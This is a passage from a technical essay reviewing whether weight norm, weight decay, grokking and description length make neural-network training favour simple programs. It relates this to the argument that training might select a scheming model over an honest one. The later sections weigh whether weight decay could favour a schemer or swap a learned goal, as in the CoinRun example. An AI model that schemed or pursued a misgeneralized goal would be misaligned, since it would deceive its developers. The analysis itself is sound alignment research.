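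The squared norm of the first layer equals its number of non-zero weights, which is also the number of variables in the formula, counting repeats. For example, "($x_1$ and not $x_2$) or $x_3$" has a squared norm of 3. The smallest squared norm for a function therefore equals the length of the shortest formula of this type. This holds at every size, not just in a limit.

But a function with a short program can need a long formula. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd, can be computed in one line of code. For seven inputs, its shortest formula has 448 entries, the most that any function of seven inputs can need.

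Mingard and colleagues trained networks with seven inputs by a random search that preferred low error and, in some runs, low norm. On the parity of four of the inputs, the search with a norm penalty found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. The penalty improved accuracy for parities of up to four inputs, but not for longer ones. On the parity of all seven inputs, accuracy on unseen cases got worse with more training data. The preference for low norm made these networks favour functions that are simple as formulas, not simple functions in general.

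| | Networks | Measure of the weights | What it matches | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Looped transformers with weights on a grid | Squared norm | Program length divided by its logarithm | The ratio approaches 1 |
| Jacot | ResNets | Weighted sum of absolute weights | Circuit size, mixed with smoothness | The circuit may be the square of the smallest |
| Mingard | Two layers, first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1 | Squared norm of the first layer | Length of a logical formula | Exactly |

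In each case the architecture acts like a programming language, and a low norm means that the function can be written as a short program in that language. Anyone arguing from low norm to short programs has to show that the model is looped.

### Counting weights and measuring them

Musat's theorem holds for the sum of the weights' absolute values, their squares, or any higher power, always with the same $K/\log K$. The choice of power doesn't matter because the networks in the proof store the program in weights of the smallest allowed size, $\delta$, and for these weights every such sum is their number times a constant. The theorem is in effect about how many weights are non-zero, and it applies to the norm because the grid forces each non-zero weight to have size at least $\delta$.

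Outside these minimal networks, the two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a unit receives a hundred copies of the same signal and has to pass it on at full strength. It could use one weight of 1, for a squared L2 norm of 1, or a hundred weights of 0.01, which lowers the squared norm to 0.01.

The step size also matters. With $\delta = 0.001$, the 50,000 weights that store a million-bit program add only 0.05 to the squared norm, about as much as a single weight of 0.22. On a grid that fine, a network can store a great deal of arbitrary information with almost no increase in norm. Common floating-point formats allow non-zero weights far smaller than 0.001.

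In defence of the assumption, Musat notes that computers always store weights with limited precision, and that hardware costs are pushing developers toward lower precision. Researchers have trained large language models in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. For such a model, the assumption is realistic and the squared norm counts the non-zero weights. For a model with finely graded weights, the theorem still holds in the limit but implies little about networks of realistic size.

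### How long is long enough?

The figure of 50,000 weights for a million-bit program is also only the leading term. With the matrix size from Musat's proof, the program takes up about 375,000 non-zero entries in a matrix with 2,518 rows and columns. Each entry encodes fewer than three bits instead of 20, partly because Musat chose the size to make the proof work in the limit. A matrix with 4,000 rows and columns lowers the total to about 160,000 non-zero weights, counting the weights that read the matrix but not those of the interpreter. That is still about three times the leading term. Even for a trillion-bit program, the best matrix size needs nearly twice the leading term.

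The reader can also account for most of the norm. Most of its weights have size 1. With $\delta = 0.1$ and Musat's matrix size, the stored program contributes about 3,800 to the squared norm and the reader about 22,700. A network with a smaller norm may well exist, since the construction only gives an upper limit on the smallest norm.

The theorem is about a limit, so these numbers don't count against it, but they do mean it can't rank two functions whose shortest programs are close in length. If one function's shortest program has 1,000,000 bits and another's has 1,000,100, the theorem doesn't determine which function needs the larger norm. The shortest programs for two models that differ only in their goals may be at least that close in length.

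### The best network and a random network

The theorem describes the smallest norm that any network could have. Musat leaves open whether training gets anywhere near that norm, but no algorithm can find it in every case. If one could, a short program could use that algorithm to find and output the first string whose smallest norm is above, say, a trillion trillion. But a string with a smallest norm that large has no short program, so this is a contradiction. The closer the smallest norm comes to program length, the more it shares the property that makes program length impossible to compute.

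In practice training doesn't need to reach the exact minimum norm, and a network with a fairly low norm still has a fairly short description. But we can't use the theorem to predict which of the many such networks training will find.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction starts from a universal prior, which gives a function a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the probability. If small random weights produced functions with about these probabilities, the theorem would support Nesov's argument that functions with short descriptions take up more of weight space.

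Musat looked for such a match in looped transformers and reports a partial negative result. He lets the networks grow without limit and draws every weight independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance that the norm is below any fixed value shrinks to zero, so almost no network has the small norm that corresponds to a short program.

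Now suppose the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite. To output anything, a network needs a neuron with a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered over a vast number of positions rarely produce such a neuron. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a billion, at most about one network in 50,000 ever outputs a symbol or halts. The universal prior, by contrast, gives every working program a fixed probability above zero.

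The result doesn't rule out a match altogether. In the first case, networks with large norms could still compute functions with short programs, and Musat hasn't calculated how often they do. He also considers only independent weights in ever larger networks. Earlier work on networks without loops was more positive. But Musat's theorem about the smallest norm does not by itself show that random weights favour short programs, so Nesov's argument needs separate evidence.

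### Does step-by-step reasoning count as a loop?

A standard language model sends each token, a word or piece of a word, through a fixed stack of layers once. This limits the computation in one pass, so no such network can run arbitrary programs that way. But when the model writes text, each new token is added to its input and the same weights run again. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, the whole process is a loop, with the text as its memory.

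Musat cites several proofs that transformers can carry out any computation by reasoning in text, even with constant-precision weights. His own proof doesn't directly cover this case, because his network keeps its full internal state from one round to the next, while a model reasoning in text passes on only the symbols it writes. He suggests that such a model could write the row and column pointers as binary numbers, using small circuits to convert them. That seems plausible, though he doesn't work out the details.

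So language models that reason in text probably meet the looping condition in principle, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Musat's network reads its stored program one entry at a time, so a million-bit program takes over six million rounds to load. A language model that wrote a token in each round would write millions of tokens before the program started. Real models also have a limited context, while the theorem needs unlimited memory. This is a version of Vendrov's objection that short programs have the advantage only when the amount of computation doesn't matter.

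Which results are relevant also depends on the stage of training. When a model is trained to predict the next token of existing text, it makes each prediction in a single pass, without first writing out reasoning of its own, so results about circuits seem to fit better. Later training often rewards the model for the outcome of long written reasoning, which is closer to the computation of a looped network. The theorem is more directly relevant to language models that loop over their layers internally, which some developers now build, although these too run for a limited number of rounds.

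### The choice of programming language

Musat's theorem holds for every universal programming language, because the constant that separates Kolmogorov complexity in two languages makes no difference to the ratio in the limit. Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of language, and the theorem can't be used to decide which language is the right one.

Musat's worry that one can pick a language to suit any notion of simplicity therefore remains. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that one can do this for any finite set of hypotheses that fit some finite data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result of Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, is optimal under Solomonoff's theory for some choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) concludes that without a principled way to choose the machine, the theory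 either depends on an arbitrary language or is essentially uncomputable and therefore useless as a guide.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proposes a way to make the choice less arbitrary. It replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility to a particular observer. The observer has a universal computer and a store of everything already available to it, which the paper calls an information vantage point. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it with access to this store. For example, to produce the text of *Hamlet*, an observer with nothing relevant in the store needs the whole text, perhaps compressed. An observer with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and one who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

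Any language the observer can already use is in the store, so a program can switch to it by including a short pointer. This makes the choice of underlying computer matter much less. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor which favours short programs relative to the store can lose to another predictor only by a limited amount. The limit is the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the store doesn't provide, plus a small constant. A predictor with the answers built in can win by a wide margin, but no short program could have produced those answers from the store.

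This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict well, because what they have available is a fact about their situation. It is less helpful for working out what training will produce, because that requires first specifying what is in the store of a half-trained network. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the store might contain common computing operations for an untrained model, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. Including the training data or the weights could change the ranking a great deal, because a complicated human idea may need only a short pointer relative to a model trained on most of the internet.

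They also consider it an open question whether real networks favour all short programs or only functions that narrow networks can compute, and they note that nobody yet knows whether practical training methods minimize Jacot's measure.

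## Whether training selects networks with small weights

Musat's theorem supports the simplicity argument only if training pushes networks toward the smallest possible norm. Weight decay, which developers usually apply, could do this. Gradient descent might also favour small weights without weight decay, because of the path it takes through weight space.

### Two kinds of weight decay

The older way to keep weights small is the L2 penalty. Instead of the loss $L(w)$ alone, training minimizes

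$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ at every step. Every weight therefore shrinks by the fraction $\eta\lambda$, and the penalty and weight decay are the same thing.

They come apart under Adam, the optimizer behind most language-model training. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the resulting update:

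$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda\theta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is the gradient's typical size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose two weights both equal 1, but the first has a typical gradient size of 0.01 and the second has one of 1. The penalty then shrinks the first weight 100 times as fast as the second.

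Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter fixed this unevenness with AdamW, which takes the shrinkage out of the division:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction again. This is decoupled weight decay, and it is the usual kind in language-model training.

But AdamW no longer minimizes the loss plus a penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the pull of the data on each weight balances $\lambda w$, so a weight that hardly affects the loss ends up small. AdamW divides out the strength of the data's pull and keeps little more than its direction, so the two forces balance somewhere else. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, worked out where for training that computes each gradient on the whole dataset. If such a run converges, under mild conditions on the learning rate, it ends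 at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$. (Such a point is called a KKT point, and it need not be the actual minimum.)

For a typical $\lambda$ of 0.1, the limit is 10. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than that, so the constraint excludes very little. Two networks that minimize the loss and stay inside the limit satisfy the condition equally well, even if one has twice the norm of the other.

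Real training uses small batches and stops before it converges, so the theorem doesn't describe an actual run. The theorem is still a problem for applying Musat's compression result, which assumes that training minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the squared norm. Musat also notes that the classical Bayesian interpretation of the penalty, in which the squared norm corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights, does not hold under decoupled decay.

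### Small norm without a penalty

When many settings of a linear model's weights fit the data exactly and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the setting with the smallest norm. Training therefore favors small weights in this case, even though the loss does not penalize large ones.

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, which approaches zero as the correct answer's score rises but never reaches it. Suppose a linear classifier already puts every training example on the right side. Doubling all its weights makes it more confident about every example, so the loss can always go lower, and the norm grows without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights nevertheless settle on a direction:

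$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

Each $x_n$ is a training example, with its sign flipped if its label is negative. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of $\hat w$, the smallest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the lowest-scoring examples, and those examples determine $\hat w$.

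The process is very slow. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the error in the direction only halves and the norm doubles. So training favours small weights here only in the sense that it reduces the norm needed for a given margin, not the norm itself. Soudry and colleagues add that the result is specific to gradient descent and that optimizers like Adam have a different bias.

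*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, such as $L$-layer ReLU networks without biases. Lyu and Li divide the lowest score on any training example by $\|\theta\|^L$ to get a normalized margin. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never falls. The direction of the weights approaches KKT points of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1.

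That problem has only one solution for a linear classifier, but a deep network can have many KKT points, and some may have much larger norms than the best one. Progress can also be extremely slow. When Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising slowly. They reached about 0.0012 by raising the learning rate as the loss fell, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$, a level nobody reaches when training a model for use.

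Both results also assume that the model gets every training example right. A language model never does this when it predicts the next word of ordinary web text, because the same words can continue in many ways. The theorems therefore apply better to later training on small sets of examples than to pretraining.

### When every norm grows

Could the preference for small norm be a general law, perhaps with a different norm for each architecture? Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a very small counterexample. A linear network with at least two layers has to fill in the missing entry $x$ of the matrix

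$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the usual matrix norms are smallest at $x = 0$. But the determinant of this matrix is $-1$ for every $x$. A network that starts from random weights computes a matrix with a positive determinant half the time, and Razin and Cohen show that gradient descent with very small steps, starting from suitably balanced weights, can't change the determinant's sign.

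So in half of all cases, the determinant has to stay positive as the network fits the data. This means the top-left entry, $x$, times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two, which is close to 1. Since the bottom-right entry approaches zero, $x$ has to grow without limit. When the loss has fallen to 0.0001, $x$ is at least about 70. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, and so does the weight norm, because small weights can't produce a huge matrix.

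Meanwhile the matrix approaches rank one. Training lowers the rank without limiting the norm, so Razin and Cohen suggest that rank may better describe the bias of gradient descent.

The example doesn't need the zero to be exact. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01, nothing has to go to infinity, but in those same runs $x$ still ends up at 100 or more, whereas the smallest-norm solution has $x = 0$. The example does need training to have no weight penalty, because any fixed L2 penalty would stop the weights from growing forever.

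This counts against the norm rather than against simplicity, because the norm rises here as the matrix gets simpler, meaning lower in rank. Someone who judged simplicity by the norm during training would conclude that the matrix was getting more complex.

### Normalization and the effective learning rate

Modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale a vector of internal values to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into one, multiplying all of that layer's weights by ten doesn't change the network's output, because the normalization divides the ten back out. Shrinking them all by the same factor has no effect either, so weight decay can't make the function simpler just by shrinking these weights.

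It does change how fast the layer learns. Adam's steps have a roughly fixed size, so each one turns a short weight vector further than a long one. Researchers call the ratio $\eta/\|W\|$ the effective learning rate. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that weight decay works mainly as a second control on the learning rate, although it is known as a way to keep models simple.

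Their argument rests on a balance between two forces. Take a layer with a $K \times C$ matrix of weights. Each Adam step moves every weight by about $\eta$, mostly at right angles to the existing weight vector, which adds about $\eta^2 KC$ to the squared norm. Decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$. The norm stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

$$\|W\| \propto \sqrt{KC\,\eta/\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} \propto \sqrt{\eta\lambda}.$$

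Quadrupling the decay, for example, halves the norm and doubles the relative size of each step.

In the first formula, the norm depends only on the size of the matrix and two settings that the developers chose, not on what the layer computes. Two models with the same architecture and training settings should therefore end up with about the same norm in these layers, even if one model has a much simpler goal than the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer simplicity from the norm of a trained model.

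The formula describes an equilibrium, and layers take time to reach it. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked one matrix in the first attention layer of a language model and found that its norm approached the equilibrium exponentially, over around $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell throughout training. Some weights also don't feed into a normalization layer, and their norm can still affect the function.

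The same balance may help explain why AdamW works better than Adam with a penalty. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), AdamW's decoupled weight decay leads all the normalized layers to rotate at the same rate, while a penalty inside Adam disrupts this. If so, AdamW's success isn't evidence that small norms are good in themselves.

### What decay does in language models

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether the final norm matters. The researchers trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. The runs ended with the same norm and training loss but different error rates on new images. The penalized loss was also the same, so it can't explain why some networks generalized better.

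The paper's explanation is that weight decay stops the network from driving its loss to zero, so the random noise in SGD persists. This noise then steers training toward networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Consistent with this, test error depended mostly on the product $\eta\lambda$.

"Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?" reports experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on web text. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without decay, so decay wasn't preventing overfitting. Another model was trained without decay, but with its learning rate adjusted at each step to copy the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. Its loss curve matched theirs throughout training.

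Decay also kept training stable in bfloat16, the low-precision number format that developers normally use. The matched run without decay broke down partway through. Weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" according to the abstract, but only "seldom" useful according to the paper's conclusion. The results on repeated data below suggest that the weaker claim is easier to defend.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader set of tests of this kind. Each compared two runs with very different learning rates and norms but the same ratio of learning rate to norm. Across 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to a billion parameters, the median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025, and none was above 0.005. Changing only the random starting weights made a difference of about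 0.011.

The researchers also made the norm grow faster than usual late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate, and the final loss improved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay helps because small weights are better. However, the match isn't perfect, and it got about eight times worse when they removed one kind of normalization and froze the adjustable scales in another. They don't yet know why.

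*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that large weight decay sped up short training runs but that its advantage narrowed in longer ones, as one might expect if weight decay controls the speed of training.

These experiments don't directly test the simplicity argument. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the loss, and warn that runs with matching loss curves may still differ in what they have learned. Hubinger assumes that the candidate models perform equally well in training, so comparing only their losses couldn't tell them apart. Norm could in principle affect which of them training produces without affecting the loss. But the usual reason to think it does is that weight decay helps, and these experiments explain most of that help in another way.

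### Repeated data

By contrast, models that see the same text many times can need much stronger weight decay than usual. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens, with several passes through the data. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters overfitted and did worse on new text than one with 600 million. Once they tuned the weight decay along with the learning rate and number of passes, larger models were consistently better. The best decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, for the two largest. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that a 30-million-parameter model needed decay as high as 1.6 when the data repeated many times.

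Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the effect. In the simplest version of their model, repetition adds

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

to the loss on new text, where $R$ is the number of extra passes, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of unique tokens. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient $P$ by about 70%.

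So decay seems to work against memorization when memorization would help. This is the best evidence from language models that decay favours one kind of solution over another. It doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because more decay also means a higher effective learning rate, and Lovelace and colleagues kept the ordinary learning rate fixed. Kim and colleagues tuned the two together, which makes it less likely that decay was only a substitute for a higher learning rate. A cleaner test would match the effective learning rates, as Liu and colleagues did.

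This regime may become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining mostly teaches a model to predict text. If developers give the model goals, they do so largely afterwards, by fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Does weight decay pull the weights toward zero during this later training?

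The timescale of weight decay, $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps for learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, suggests that fine-tuning hardly selects for small weights. In D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, which lasted 50,000 steps, the peak learning rate was 0.0006, so with a decay of 0.1 the timescale is about 8,300 steps. Fine-tuning typically uses a much lower learning rate. At 0.00001 and the same decay, the timescale is 500,000 steps, and weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.2% over 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

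Other features of this stage keep the model close to where it started. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning if its outputs drift too far from those of the original. They may also freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added ones. Weight decay then pulls the added weights toward zero, which moves the model back toward its pretrained state. Even without such measures, gradient descent tends to stay near its starting point. Lyu and Li note that in linear models with squared error, it converges to the solution closest to where it began.

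A fine-tuned model's total weight norm mostly reflects its pretraining, so the relevant quantity for goals is probably the size of the change from the pretrained weights. As with Ebtekar and colleagues' relative measure of simplicity, a complicated goal that the pretrained model already represents could need only a tiny change. A bias toward small changes therefore needn't favour a simple goal like making paperclips over what the developers want.

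### Grokking

The closest thing to an experiment on Hubinger's comparison comes from tiny networks that do arithmetic. In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues found that a network could memorize its training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn to generalize perfectly. They called this grokking. The network gives the same answers on the training data before and after the change, but produces them by different mechanisms.

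Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied it mainly in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trains on some of them. It can memorize the answers, or it can use a general method that earlier researchers had found inside such networks. That method treats the numbers as angles. For each possible answer $c$, it adds up

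$$\cos\!\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

over a few frequencies $\omega$, and the total is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

In one run, the network had memorized the training data by step 200, when its weight norm peaked. The norm then fell. The loss on new sums began to drop around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

Varma and colleagues explain this by how efficient each mechanism is, meaning how confident an answer it produces for a given weight norm. Greater confidence lowers the training loss but requires larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. If the general method gives the same confidence with smaller weights, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that method and weakening the memorized answers. The delay occurs because the general method takes longer to learn. In a simplified simulation, the network never generalized when they made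 the general method less efficient, and it generalized without delay when both mechanisms developed at the same speed.

The theory predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorization should be more efficient than the general method. This is because memorization needs more weight for each additional training example, while the general method needs no more for a million examples than for a thousand.

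To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on datasets large enough that the networks learned the general method almost exclusively. At a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks' norm rose with dataset size, but the generalizing networks' norm didn't. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

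Varma and colleagues then took networks that had already learned the general method and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorizing and their accuracy on new sums fell to nearly zero, which the paper calls ungrokking. The networks had seen no new examples and still got the remaining old ones right, so they didn't need to change to fit the training data. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because any amount of decay favors the more efficient mechanism. Ungrokking also occurred on many other arithmetic tasks.

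Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly settled at middling accuracy on new sums. This prediction was looser than the others because the theory also allowed a network to end up with only one mechanism.

### Grokking without weight decay

Ungrokking is strong evidence that weight decay can determine which of two mechanisms a network uses when both fit the training data. But grokking doesn't always require weight decay. Power and colleagues had already seen it without any, although it is slower and harder to produce that way. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that the kind of implicit bias in gradient descent that Soudry, Lyu and their colleagues studied has the same effect, but more slowly.

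That can't cover every case. In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues described a two-layer network that groks on a regression problem with no weight decay and no fall in its norm. They argue that the network first fits the data using the features it started with, and only later learns better ones. In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues concluded that rounding errors cause many failures to grok without decay. After a network has fitted its data, gradient descent mostly scales up its weights, which lowers the loss without changing any answers, until rounding erases the remaining differences and learning stops. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without decay. On this account, decay helps networks grok partly by preventing rounding errors.

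Other theorists give the norm a central role in grokking. Musat cites his own earlier work and a theory by Etienne Boursier and colleagues, in which a network first memorizes the data and then drifts toward weights that still fit it but have a smaller norm. This account applies when weight decay is present but weak. It is compatible with grokking having some other cause when there is no decay, and a falling norm is evidently not the only route to generalization.

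### From arithmetic to goals

Grokking is the best evidence in this area for the first step of the simplicity argument. When two mechanisms give the same answers on the training data, weight decay can favour the one that needs a smaller weight norm, even after the network has learned the other. If a schemer needed a smaller weight norm than an honest model for equally confident behaviour, the same pressure would favour the schemer.

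The strength of that pressure depends on the gap in weight norm between the competing networks. In these experiments, memorizing each new example takes additional norm, so enough data can make the gap between memorizing and generalizing arbitrarily large. A schemer and an honest model have both learned the general rule, so more data doesn't widen the gap between them. It stays at the difference in norm needed to represent one goal instead of the other.

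A small gap between the two mechanisms takes a very long time to affect which one the network uses. In one run with 1,532 examples, where the mechanisms were closely matched, accuracy on new sums stayed around 55% for ten million passes through the data before the network generalized fully. Pretraining typically involves one pass or a handful, and fine-tuning is shorter still.

The arithmetic task is also unusual in having one general method that needs only small weights, one memorizing method that needs larger ones, and apparently nothing in between, which is why the switch between them is so sharp. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in realistic models too, but note that these contain many mechanisms that each contribute something different, and that efficiency is harder to define when no single mechanism gets everything right.

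Ungrokking may be the result that applies most directly to goals, and it doesn't require a schemer. Suppose a CoinRun agent had learned to go for the coin because the coin moved around in training, and its developers then trained it for a long time on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. If running right requires a smaller weight norm than finding the coin, weight decay could gradually replace finding the coin with running right while the agent's training score stayed perfect.

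## Description length and flatness as measures of simplicity

Weight norm depends on how large the weights are, but not on how precisely training has to set them. A weight of 0.02 adds almost nothing to the norm, even if the network fails whenever the fifth decimal place is wrong. Description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a model in a given code, depends on both. For one simple code, it is the sum of a term for weight norm and a term for flatness.

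### Sending a network in two parts

Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* describes a sender who has the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network with an agreed architecture and transmits its weights, followed by its error on each example. The receiver runs the network, corrects the errors and recovers the outputs exactly. The minimum description length principle favours the network that makes this two-part code shortest, so extra detail in the weights is worth sending only if it shortens the encoded errors by more than it adds.

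In an efficient code, a value takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the sender and receiver both assign it probability $p$. If they expect the weights to follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with a fixed width $\sigma$, and the sender rounds every weight to the same fine grid, then a weight $w$ takes $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats plus a constant (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If they also expect Gaussian errors, the total length of the encoded weights and errors is the usual squared error plus a penalty on the squared weight norm, which is weight decay.

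So weight decay minimizes a description length. But Hinton and van Camp thought this code wasted many bits, because it encodes every weight at the same precision. A network may work just as well when some weights are only roughly right.

### The cost of a noisy weight

In their improved code, the sender has a Gaussian distribution of acceptable values for each weight, with centre $w$ and a width $s$ equal to the noise the sender tolerates in that weight. The sender uses random bits to pick one value from this distribution and transmits it rounded to a very fine grid.

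This takes many bits, but the sender gets most of them back. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can run the sender's training procedure, reconstruct the cloud and work out which random bits picked the value. The sender could have used those bits to carry another message, so they don't count toward the network's description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this trick to Wallace in 1990.

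Write $P$ for the Gaussian that both sides agreed on, $Q$ for the cloud and $t$ for the grid spacing. Sending a value $v$ costs $-\ln t - \ln P(v)$ nats, and the refund is $-\ln t - \ln Q(v)$. The grid spacing cancels, which leaves an average cost of

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(v) - \ln P(v)].$$

The average of $v^2$ over the cloud is $w^2+s^2$, so the average of $-\ln P(v)$ is $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) + (w^2+s^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. The average of $-\ln Q(v)$ is $\ln(s\sqrt{2\pi}) + \tfrac12$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

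$$\text{cost}(w,s) = \frac{w^2+s^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 + \ln\frac{\sigma}{s}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a weight of 1 with a tolerated noise of 0.1 has a description length of about 2.31 nats. Shrinking the weight to 0 reduces this by 0.5 nats. Keeping the weight at 1 and raising the tolerated noise to 0.5 reduces it by about 1.49 nats. For the weight of 0.02 that must be accurate to about 0.00001, the norm contributes 0.0002 nats and the precision about 11.

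Adding up the cost over all the weights gives

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \sum_i\left(\frac{s_i^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 + \ln\frac{\sigma}{s_i}\right).$$

The first term is the squared weight norm. The second depends only on how much noise each weight tolerates, which is a measure of flatness.

How much noise should the sender tolerate? Suppose the total training loss, in nats, has curvature $h$ in the direction of some weight, so that noise of width $s$ raises the loss by $hs^2/2$ on average. If we add this to the cost and minimize, the best choice is $s^2 = 1/(h + 1/\sigma^2)$, and the weight contributes

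$$\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(1+\sigma^2 h)$$

to the total. With $\sigma = 1$, noise of 0.1 is best for a curvature of 99, and noise of 0.5 for a curvature of 3. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its curvature is zero and the sender can transmit it as pure noise around zero, for nothing. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a short description.

Hinton and van Camp also let training choose $\sigma$. The best $\sigma^2$ is the average of $w^2+s^2$ over the weights, which simplifies the total to the sum of $\ln(\sigma/s_i)$. Doubling every weight then adds at most 0.69 nats per weight, and doubling the tolerated noise as well cancels the increase. So when training chooses $\sigma$, the total depends on the size of the weights only relative to the noise they tolerate.

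### Flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued directly from flatness, defining a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Any point in the region will do, so describing the network only requires saying where the region is. That takes about 10 bits if the region fills a thousandth of the available space, and about 20 if it fills a millionth. They concluded, without assuming Gaussian weights, that flat minima correspond to simple networks that are unlikely to overfit.

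The cost of the noisy weights also appears in a family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds. Fix the distribution $P$ before looking at the data, then train and pick any cloud $Q$. In one standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

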